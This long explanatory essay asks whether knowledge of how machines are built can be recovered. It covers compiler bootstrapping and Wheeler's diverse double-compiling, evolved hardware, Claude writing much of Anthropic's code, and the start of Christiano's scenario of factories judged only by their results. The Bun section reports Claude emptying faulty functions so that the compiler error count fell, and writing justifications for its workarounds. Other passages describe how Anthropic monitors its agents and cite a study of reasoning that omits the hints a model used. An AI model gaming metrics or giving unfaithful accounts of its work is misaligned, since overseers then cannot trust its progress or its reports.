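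Debian, a major Linux distribution, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Its release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it would block new packages that fail the reproducibility test, as well as updates that cause existing packages to start failing it. Gevers (2026) added in *Re: bits from the release team* that some packages would need exceptions.

If everyone uses the same faulty compiler, though, they can all get the same faulty binary. The security researcher David A. Wheeler developed a check for this in a 2005 paper and extended it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose someone wants to know whether binary A really corresponds to its published source code:

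1. They choose a second compiler, T, with a separate origin. They use T to compile the source code of A's parent, the compiler that originally built A.
2. They use the resulting compiler to compile the source code of A.
3. They compare the new binary with A, bit by bit.

The compiler from step 1 will usually be a different binary from A's original parent, because T translates source code in its own way. But the two have the same source code, so they should produce the same output. If the binary from step 2 is identical to A, then A's source code describes it accurately. This holds only if the parent always produces the same output from the same input and T has no fault that affects the test. T can be slow or limited, as long as it can compile the parent.

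Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted. Developers later applied it to Mes, using three major versions of GCC on three Linux distributions, and got identical binaries every time. Wheeler considers the result encouraging but limited, because three versions of GCC have too much in common to be independent checks.

Passing the test means only that people can study a compiler's source code instead of its binary. The compiler may still have faults or fail to do what its users want. In 2016, people discovered that a Microsoft compiler was adding code to programs to report on their use, which Wheeler's check would not typically have caught. The idea for the check was also nearly lost. Henry Spencer, another programmer, had thought of it first but never pursued it and eventually forgot it.

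### What still lies outside in 2026

A modern compiler can now be built almost entirely from the 357-byte seed. In *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, Zakaria (2026) describes building a current version of Clang, the main free alternative to GCC, with an AI model's help on the later steps. He then used it to compile two widely used code libraries, and all 236 tests he ran passed. An automatic audit found only two programs in the process that the project hadn't built itself, the seed and a shell (the program that carries out typed commands).

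*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) proposes starting from the shell instead. Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can run in any standard shell, so it needs no binary seed of its own. A developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) pointed out that this is circular, because every such shell he knew of was a C program that needed a C compiler. Huberdeau's answer relies on Wheeler's method. Several shells with different histories exist, and a fault would have to affect all of them in the same way to escape a comparison.

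Another new project, shpack, can build a version of GCC from a few hundred bytes in about two minutes. According to a developer in Guix's chat logs, shpack needs a running copy of Linux, whereas the older project live-bootstrap can start without one.

Even without Linux, a computer runs firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. In *Practicalities*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, anton (2024) suggests replacing the firmware with coreboot, a free alternative. But coreboot works only on some computers, and someone has to build it in a trustworthy way too.

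Wheeler thinks the hardware beneath the firmware is fundamentally harder to check. Chip designers often buy parts of a design from suppliers who forbid them to see the details. There is also no simple way to tell whether two chips are the same, though researchers have developed an X-ray technique that might eventually be used to compare a finished chip with its design.

Most people use software whose line of compilers has not been fully rebuilt from source code. *Dev bootstrappable builds*, a page from a wiki for software developers, notes that Debian and many other mainstream Linux distributions still depend on ready-made binaries at some stage. In January 2025, Guix's full build worked only on PC processors, and the project was still adapting it to ARM chips, the kind in most phones.

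### Why a robot factory would be harder to recover

Programmers recovered a way to build GCC that hardly anyone had practised for years, which is encouraging for anyone worried about losing the knowledge of how machines are made. They also kept control while that knowledge was lost, because they could still edit the source code, switch to another compiler or stop building new versions. But Thompson's result limits that control, because a programmer who edits the source code can't be certain that the binary will do only what the source code describes.

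Recovery would be harder with robots than with software, mainly because software copies exactly. People can check whether two binaries match by comparing every bit, without knowing which bits are important. Two robots from the same production line always differ slightly, so engineers have to decide what to measure and how much variation to allow. They can miss a difference in anything they don't measure, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

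A robot factory's description is software, so people could still compare the copies in different machines exactly. This would reveal an altered copy, but not whether the finished robots match the description. To test that, engineers could build a robot from the same description in a second factory with different equipment and compare it with one from the first factory. This would be a rough physical version of Wheeler's check, and it would detect some kinds of drift.

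When a software build fails, a programmer can fix the mistake and try again within minutes or hours, at little expense. Factories have nothing like a 357-byte seed. People could in principle start with hand tools, make a simple lathe, and use it to make parts for a better one, but every stage would take materials and skilled labour. Even recovering a single material, Fogbank, took eight years.

People also wrote the software, and they wrote it for other people to read, so the contributor who adapted an old version of GCC to a new processor could work out how it functioned. A robot factory's instructions might be more like von Neumann's tape, which leaves out the reasons for the design. Engineers could then rebuild the whole factory, confirm that every copy was accurate, and still not know which parts they could safely change.

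## Robots, circuits and antennas designed by machines

GCC was recoverable partly because its authors had reasons for what they wrote, and later programmers could work many of them out. Some designs have no such author. In evolutionary design, a program makes random changes to a design, tests the results and builds on the best ones:

1. The program starts with a set of candidate designs, which may be random.
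2. It builds each candidate, or simulates it, and measures how well it does the job. The measurement gives each design a score.
3. It keeps the best designs and makes new ones from them, by changing a detail at random or by combining parts of two designs.
4. It returns to step 2 with the new set.

None of these steps requires a reason, so there was never a design rationale for people to forget or fail to write down. A change survives if the designs that contain it score well, and a useless change can survive alongside a useful one. Someone who asks why a wire bends to the left may learn only that the antennas with that bend did better than the others in their generation.

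### The robot arm at Cambridge

A team led from the University of Cambridge ran this loop with real robots. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a robot arm that built small crawling machines by gluing together up to five cubes. Some cubes contained a motor and a battery, and others were plain wood. Each design was a list of building steps, such as turning the structure, picking up a cube and gluing it on top. Von Neumann had also preferred a list of building steps for his tape.

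The arm carried each finished robot to a test area and switched on its motors for a few seconds while a camera measured how far it crawled. The robot's score was its average speed. The team ran the loop five times, with ten generations of ten robots in each run, so the arm built and tested 500 designs. The table gives the average speed of the three fastest robots at the start and end of each run.

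| Conditions | First generation (cm per second) | Tenth generation (cm per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Carpet, with the same motor settings for every robot | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft foam, starting from good earlier designs | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Speed at least doubled in three of the five runs. The team copied the best robots into the next generation unchanged, but these robots' scores still went up and down, so some selections were probably due to luck.

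The University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species* said the arm had done all this without human intervention, but people took every robot apart by hand and cleaned off the glue. In the last run, someone also steadied robots that might have fallen over during construction and disabled motors that looked likely to hit another cube. That run produced the fastest robots and the greatest variety of shapes.

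The team published the building steps for all 500 designs, so anyone with the same arm and cubes could make any of them again. The files don't explain why a cube sits off-centre, but each robot has at most five cubes, so an engineer could probably work it out by watching the robot crawl.

Fumiya Iida, who led the work, thinks people have little to fear from such machines. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he argues that they will always stay "within our expected boundaries and control", because engineers develop technology by understanding why and how things work. But he also says that some of the designs surprised his team. These robots stayed under control because people supplied the cubes, the arm could not hold anything heavier than 550 grams, and no robot could build another arm. Iida expects that robots like these could one day build robots themselves, which would remove the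 last of those limits. The experiment can't support his claim that such machines will always stay under control, because the claim covers machines that nobody has yet built.

### A circuit with parts that seemed unconnected

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had evolved a much stranger object in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip he used, a field-programmable gate array, whose circuits can be rewired by software. The program could change a corner of the chip containing 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from.

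The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with 542 digits. The program tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 in all. At five seconds per test, that takes about two weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. Each circuit's score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones, regardless of how it produced that difference. Because every test ran on the real chip, any physical quirk of the silicon that raised the score could become part of the design.

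The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 2,800, the best circuit had only one visible fault, a rapid flicker during one of the tones. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson used a program that held each cell's output constant and tested whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no wired path to its output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

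The 1,800 bits record exactly how to set up the circuit. But an engineer who drew a diagram from them and tidied it up would probably delete those cells, just as someone might close the hole in the pen cap to simplify the mould.

The circuit had evolved while the chip's temperature varied over about 10 degrees, and it worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In both cases, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there, so he could repair the circuit without knowing how it worked.

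### What it took to explain the circuit

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to find out what the circuit was doing. Engineers usually understand a design by dividing it into parts and giving each part a job, but an evolved circuit may not have such parts. The two researchers tried several other approaches:

- They drew the cells as ordinary logic gates. The drawing implied that most of the circuit would settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second whenever the input went high.
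- They measured power consumption, brought internal signals out to the pins of the chip, and built a detector for extremely short pulses. They found no activity while the input stayed high.
- They simulated the circuit on a computer and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither copy worked.
- They went back through the evolutionary run to the first ancestor that had responded to the tones at all, and studied its simpler behaviour.

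The circuit measured how long the input stayed high. It gave the right answer within 200 billionths of a second after the input fell, even though nothing detectable had happened while the input was high. Thompson and Layzell worked out how the later stages turned a tiny difference in starting conditions into a steady output. They also found that the cells that had seemed unconnected lay on or beside the paths of important signals and changed how long those signals were delayed. But they couldn't find where the starting difference came from. Their best guess was that some stray part of the chip slowly gained or lost electric charge.

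A circuit can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, and a program that tests each one for a few seconds can't detect this. Thompson and Layzell only partly explained this circuit, but they showed that the input returned it to the same state on every cycle, so a fault that built up over months was very unlikely.

All this effort went into 32 cells, and it depended on having the original chip and a record of the circuit's ancestors. Layzell had similar trouble with circuits that he and Jon Bird evolved to produce a regular wave. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), they found it difficult to explain exactly how those circuits worked. If robots redesigned thousands of parts in every machine generation, people would have to choose which few to investigate.

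### NASA's antenna for the ST5 satellites

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission (ST5), which carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Linden, Hornby and colleagues had used a program to evolve a bent-wire antenna small enough to fit in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide. The program simulated each shape and scored it on how strongly it transmitted in the required directions and how well it matched the radio's electronics.

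The first design had four identical arms and suited an orbit about 35,000 kilometres up. While it was being tested for flight, NASA switched to a much lower orbit, and the antenna now also had to send a signal straight along its axis. The four-armed design could not do that, because its symmetry left a dead spot there. The engineers switched to a single arm, changed how designs were scored, and had a new prototype in less than a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* adds that they used two separate evolutionary programs, each of which produced a new antenna in that time.

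A contractor had designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. The spacecraft needed two antennas, and Linden and colleagues compared combinations of the two types on a model of it. Two conventional antennas were 38% efficient, one of each type was 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. The evolved antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. These figures come from the team that evolved the antenna, but NASA chose to fly it.

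The engineers had to know what the new orbit required and why a symmetrical antenna couldn't provide it, but they didn't have to explain every bend in the wire. They also ruled out branching wires because the earlier ones had been hard to make accurately. They built this knowledge into the score and the range of shapes that the program could try. This is good evidence against the premise that people can't safely change what they don't understand, at least when they can run the search again. But the new search selected only for the qualities in the score. If the old antenna had another useful quality that nobody had noticed, the new one might have lacked it.

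### Radio and optical chips since 2024

Neural networks have made this kind of search much faster, because a network can estimate a design's performance without a full simulation. In December 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton described radio chips designed this way. In this approach, called inverse design, the designer specifies what the chip should do, and a program searches for a pattern of tiny metal squares that does it. The team said that people cannot readily interpret the resulting shapes, though the shapes can outperform conventional ones. Princeton University announced in *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) that Sengupta would direct a $10 million project by government and industry to automate more of the work.

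Chips that guide light have the same problem. *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (2026) compares their patterns to Swiss cheese and argues that engineers should try to understand them rather than accept that they work. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) gives a practical reason: a strange pattern is hard to debug if the finished chip performs differently from the simulation. The paper proposes mapping how much each small area contributes to performance. The researchers checked the map in simulation and in the laboratory by altering areas of a device that separates two wavelengths of infrared light.

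Explanations can also lead to better chips. *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) describes engineers who used a method called LIME to estimate which features of a light-separating chip affected the range of wavelengths it could handle. They then changed the design by hand and chose better starting points for the search. The new chips handled a markedly wider range than those the search had found alone, even though LIME did not explain why the features mattered.

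AI might eventually help explain these designs too. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) asks language models to read patterns of metal squares as ordinary circuits and repair the faulty ones, with a simulation to check each repair. Its authors knew of no earlier attempt. A repair that passes would show that the model's reading was useful, but not necessarily correct.

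Some machine-made designs are much easier to read. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an AI agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into the layout of a working processor in 12 hours. The agent described the circuit in the kind of code that human chip designers use and wrote tests for it, so an engineer could study the design in the usual way. The claim comes from the agent's developers and concerns a layout rather than a manufactured chip. They compare the processor's speed to that of a 2011 Intel chip. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which reports on a later version, acknowledges that the first one had a limited understanding of timing and needed very precise instructions.

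*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that Nvidia uses AI at five stages of chip design, including component layout and the verification of finished designs. Much of the world's AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so one generation of chips already helps design the next, under human direction. If AI does more of both the designing and the verifying, the system that designs a chip and the system that verifies it might share a blind spot, as the compilers compared in Wheeler's check might.

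### When a test is enough

An engineer could reply that a part that passes its tests doesn't need an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. The ST5 antenna is a strong example, because NASA knew which frequencies and directions the mission would use and could test the antenna for them in a chamber on Earth. Testing is often enough if people know how they will use a part, can reproduce those conditions, and can survive a failure.

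Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a part fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, p could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Up to 30 of the 10,000 robots that UBTECH plans to make each year might then have the fault. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

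Even three million passes are little evidence of performance in conditions that the tests left out. Thompson's circuit would have passed any number of tests at the original temperature. One circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved seemed to generate a regular wave but was picking up radio signals from nearby computers. It would have failed in a room without computers, however many tests it had passed in that laboratory.

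Designers can broaden the tests. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) warns that many inverse-designed optical chips have details too fine or sharp to manufacture reliably, and describes programs that account for manufacturing during the search. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* claims that the college's devices keep working well despite small manufacturing variations. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, though he admitted that this might not work for every chip.

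But engineers can test only for conditions they have thought of, and understanding a part helps them think of those conditions. If Thompson and Layzell were right about the stray charge, an engineer would know to ask whether it changes as the chip ages. Without that explanation, ageing would be just one of a great many things to check.

If robots redesigned one another, each redesign would change the conditions for the neighbouring parts, and somebody would have to decide which old test results still applied. A motor that passed its tests in one generation might run hotter than anyone had tested when paired with a new battery in the next. NASA engineers noticed that a spacecraft's orbit had changed and rewrote the score used to select its antenna design. In Paul Christiano's scenario of factories judged only by their results, people might not know that a comparable change had happened.

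## AI companies whose models write the code for the next models

Some AI models now help make their successors. At Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, engineers use the current Claude to write much of the software used to train and run the next one. A compiler that compiles itself only translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas Claude also determines how the code is written. Such models come closer to redesigning themselves than any other existing machines, but people still set their goals, and other companies supply their chips and electricity.

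Programmers write code that runs a training process, and that process, rather than a programmer, adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. People have therefore never understood a finished model as well as the code that trained it. If Claude writes that code, people may come to understand it less well too.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May to the shared codebase the company uses. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code.

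Anthropic counts the lines of code that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. It considers this method cautious because the tracing has gaps and some of the lines not traced to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The production count covers the company's whole codebase, so it doesn't show how much of the next model's training code Claude wrote. It also counts a line of routine set-up the same as a line that determines how a model learns.

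The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. But quantity matters for understanding, because an engineer who used to read everything she merged would now have eight times as much to read in the same working day. According to Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them.

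In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development Claude does. It rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for automation. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the August results, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains what the top level would require.

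| Level | What Claude does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Less than that, or nothing | Less than 10% |

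In February, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then examined how people and AI did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the category a level.

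An AI model graded the work of AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a risk, as is the lack of a standard method (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). A slightly stricter judge could move many tasks from "leads" to "collaborates". The upward trend is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided that the judge held February's work to the same standard as August's.

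Both of Anthropic's figures are self-reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had extensive access and could publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders still can't check for themselves.

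### What people still decide

People at Anthropic choose which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% of it. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

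Anthropic has also tried to compare Claude's judgement with its researchers'. It took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, but selecting moments when the researcher had chosen badly favours the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

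People can choose the direction of the work without following what happens afterwards. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, and adds, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one remark from a staff of thousands, but the employee was nominally in charge of the work.

People also see very little of what the agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own, were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. One monitoring program checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week, and passes about 50 of those to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records in a thousand, which implies that people see about one record in every one to two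 million. People therefore learn about the agents' behaviour almost entirely through other programs. These figures don't measure how much of Claude's code people read, because the monitors look for dangerous behaviour and engineers also read code in their ordinary work.

### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur would have recognised that employee's complaint. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the text of a program is only a by-product. What programmers mainly produce is a theory of the program, in their own heads. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to act on it intelligently and also explain and defend what one does. A programmer with the theory can:

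- explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with
- explain why each part of it is the way it is
- work out how to fit in a change that nobody had planned for

The ballpoint pen's makers would lose the second ability if they forgot why the cap has a hole. The third is the one Naur thought documents could never supply. To find the right place for a new feature, a programmer has to see that it resembles something the program already does, and Naur didn't believe written rules could capture every such resemblance.

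His best example was a compiler. The group that wrote it gave a second group the full text, with notes and a written discussion of the design, so that the second group could extend it. Several of the extensions the second group proposed ignored facilities the compiler already had, and added patches that would have spoiled its structure. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simpler solutions. Later programmers took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the first group found that the original structure was still visible but that additions had made it useless.

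Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes obvious only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. He thought a new team would do better to discard the program's text and solve the problem afresh.

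Naur based this strong claim on only a couple of cases he knew, and the second group may simply have been worse programmers. Programmers have since adapted old releases of GCC that they did not write. Naur could reply that they rebuilt the theory by working on the code, but if every success counts as rebuilding, it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. A weaker version, which is easier to test, would predict that people who have only the program text and its documentation make mistakes where the reasons for the code are missing, and keep making them for a long time.

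### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in about a year, in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how he used an unreleased Claude model to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days that May.

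He wanted to get rid of a type of bug. A Zig programmer has to remember to release each piece of memory exactly once, and Bun's developers relied partly on paying close attention. In Rust, the compiler handles much of this and rejects many programs that get it wrong. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Further copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and listed the answers in a table.
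2. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each new file and two others looked for faults in it, before another made corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning.
3. None of the code worked at first. Up to 64 copies at a time worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They then fixed failures until Bun's existing tests all passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

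Sumner estimates that the rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it. They might have needed longer, since *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* in The Pragmatic Engineer explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

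The port added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need more than eleven and a half days to read them all, longer than the port took. Sumner compared a lot of the new code with the old by eye. Otherwise he watched the agents, checked that the reviewers were catching real faults, and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

Sumner had to step in several times. When he told Claude to get everything to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. The error count would have fallen whether Claude fixed the functions or emptied them, so someone who looked only at the count would have seen good progress. Claude also began to write long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and within hours Claude stopped doing both.

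### What a million checks missed

On one version of Linux, Bun's test suite contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. The developers had written the suite in a language that did not depend on Zig, so they could run the same tests on both versions. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were running. The tests showed that the new Bun did what the old one did in every situation they covered.

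The new version has done well outside the tests too. Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. When he made each version package the same project 2,000 times, the old one used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

Still, the port broke at least 19 things that used to work, even though all the tests had passed before the merge and two Claude reviewers had looked at every line. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots, as two related compilers can. Sumner says his team has fixed all 19, but nobody knows how many others there are.

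One of these regressions came from a line in Zig that checked a result and also did the necessary work of adding a file to a list. The nearest equivalent in Rust is left out of the released version, along with everything inside it. Developers' test builds worked correctly, but in the released version some web pages stopped updating properly as people edited them. The two lines look almost the same, so a reader would have to know that the check also added the file to spot the error.

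In another case, Bun's original code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048. The translated code used blocks of 64, with a comment saying that this was a placeholder until a later stage of the work. The limit on stored names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached it. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but it was among a million new lines of code and nobody acted on it.

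The weaker version of Naur's claim predicts mistakes like these two. But 19 regressions in half a million lines is not many, and the team fixed them within weeks, so the missing theory did little harm here. The copies of Claude worked only from the old text, two guides and the tests, and that was nearly enough for a translation.

The port is a poor test of Naur's stronger claim, because the person who best understood Bun supervised it. Sumner also chose a very literal translation so that his team could still navigate the code. He says that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. He works for Anthropic and was describing his own project, but the samples he prints side by side do look alike. His team could keep the theory they already had, and they no longer have to remember some of it, because the compiler now enforces rules about memory.

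Sumner plans to rework Bun's code gradually until it looks more like ordinary Rust, and each step will take it further from the Zig that his team wrote. If Claude does most of that work too, the team's knowledge of Bun will become outdated. Naur's claim would get a fairer test in a few years, if people who had never seen the Zig version had to add something new to Bun without Claude.

### Programmers who learn with AI help

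Sumner could supervise because he had written the original by hand. A programmer who starts now may never get that practice, much as later supervisors of an automated plant may never have run it by hand. In a randomised trial also from Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning.

In the experiment, 52 programmers, most of them junior, had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They all used Python regularly but had never used Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the code on request. Afterwards they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

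The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and the researchers think this is partly how they learned.

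The trial had only 52 participants, and its results are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 4 to about 30 points. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial measured how well they picked up something new in about an hour, not whether experienced programmers lose what they already know. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, and agents that do the whole job might leave people with even less to learn from.

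People who handed the work to the assistant mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65% or more. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to use the assistant in these ways, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were already better programmers or more curious.

### What a flat revert rate would show

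If programmers understand less of the code they approve, more bad code should get through. Developers often deal with a bad change by reverting it, which means restoring the earlier version. A company might let AI write most of its code and find that the share of changes its developers later revert stays flat.

No increase in changes that soon had to be undone would count against the worry that reviewers have stopped understanding the code they approve, because such reviewers should let more of those changes through. This evidence would also come from ordinary work, whereas Shen and Tamkin set people an exercise. The reviewers might have understood the code well enough, or tests and automatic checks might have caught what they missed.

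But developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and find undoing the change easier than repairing it. Sumner's team repaired the 19 regressions in Bun and kept the port, so those faults would hardly have affected a revert rate. The number of failures can also rise while the rate stays flat. If developers revert 2% of changes and the number of changes doubles, the number of failures doubles too.

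The main difficulty with using the revert rate, the share of code changes later undone, to measure understanding is that it would stay flat whether reviewers understood the code perfectly or not at all, as long as the code was good. To test their understanding, a company could pick some recently approved changes and ask the reviewers what would break if someone removed a particular line.

### Explanations that models write

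One reply is that people can ask the model about its code. No earlier automatic tool could answer questions about its own work, and nobody could question the retired staff of the Fogbank plant or an evolved circuit. Programmers already ask models about code. In a survey, Anthropic found that its staff use Claude most often to fix errors and to learn about the codebase, though the company also raises the question of how they will maintain their technical expertise. Many employees, but not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, a standard that at Anthropic includes being clear enough for another engineer to build on.

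The reply depends on the explanations being accurate. In an early study, Sami Sarsa and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's Codex model explain short teaching programs and found that about two-thirds of its line-by-line explanations were correct. Codex is now obsolete, and current models can repair far more complicated programs, which would be difficult without some accurate account of what the code does. People can also test an explanation by running the code.

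It is harder to check an explanation of why the code was written a certain way. A model can give a plausible reason for almost any line, whether or not that reason had anything to do with how the line was written. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied a related problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and, when a model had evidently used a hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

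The experiment tested models from early 2025 on quiz questions, so the percentages may not apply to a current model that explains its code. It still makes it unsafe to assume that a fluent explanation gives the real cause. The same problem appeared on a small scale at Bun, when Claude wrote long justifications for workarounds that Sumner thought should not have been there.

For many purposes, an engineer needs to know what will happen if she changes a line of code, not why the model actually wrote it. An explanation that the model made up afterwards may still predict that correctly. She could test it by asking the model what would fail without the line, then removing the line. With software this takes minutes, and she can put the line back. In a factory, she might have to stop production and wait months for a part to wear out, so she would be tempted to trust the model's explanation without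 testing it.

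## Paul Christiano's scenario of factories judged only by their results

An engineer who can't wait months to test a model's explanation of a factory can still look at what the factory delivers. In 2021, Paul Christiano wrote a short story about a world where robots build nearly everything and people settle for knowing only the results, which are excellent for a long time.

Christiano once ran a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want). In his story, alignment is harder than he expects and society handles AI better than he expects, yet the outcome is still worse than he expects. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile in each respect, so he thought each fairly unlikely, and he did not offer the story as a forecast.

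### How people lose track

At first, AI systems take over running factories, warehouses and building sites, and help to design the robots. Investors put in large sums and nobody is sure whether it is a bubble, but people can still follow what is happening.

Then the factories become too complicated for people to judge from the plans. An engineer can't say why one robot design is better than another, or how much cost-cutting has reduced a factory's durability. So people stop training AI systems to produce designs that look good to an engineer and train them on outcomes instead. They check that the products sell, that the shareholders get paid, and that the cities survive simulated wars.

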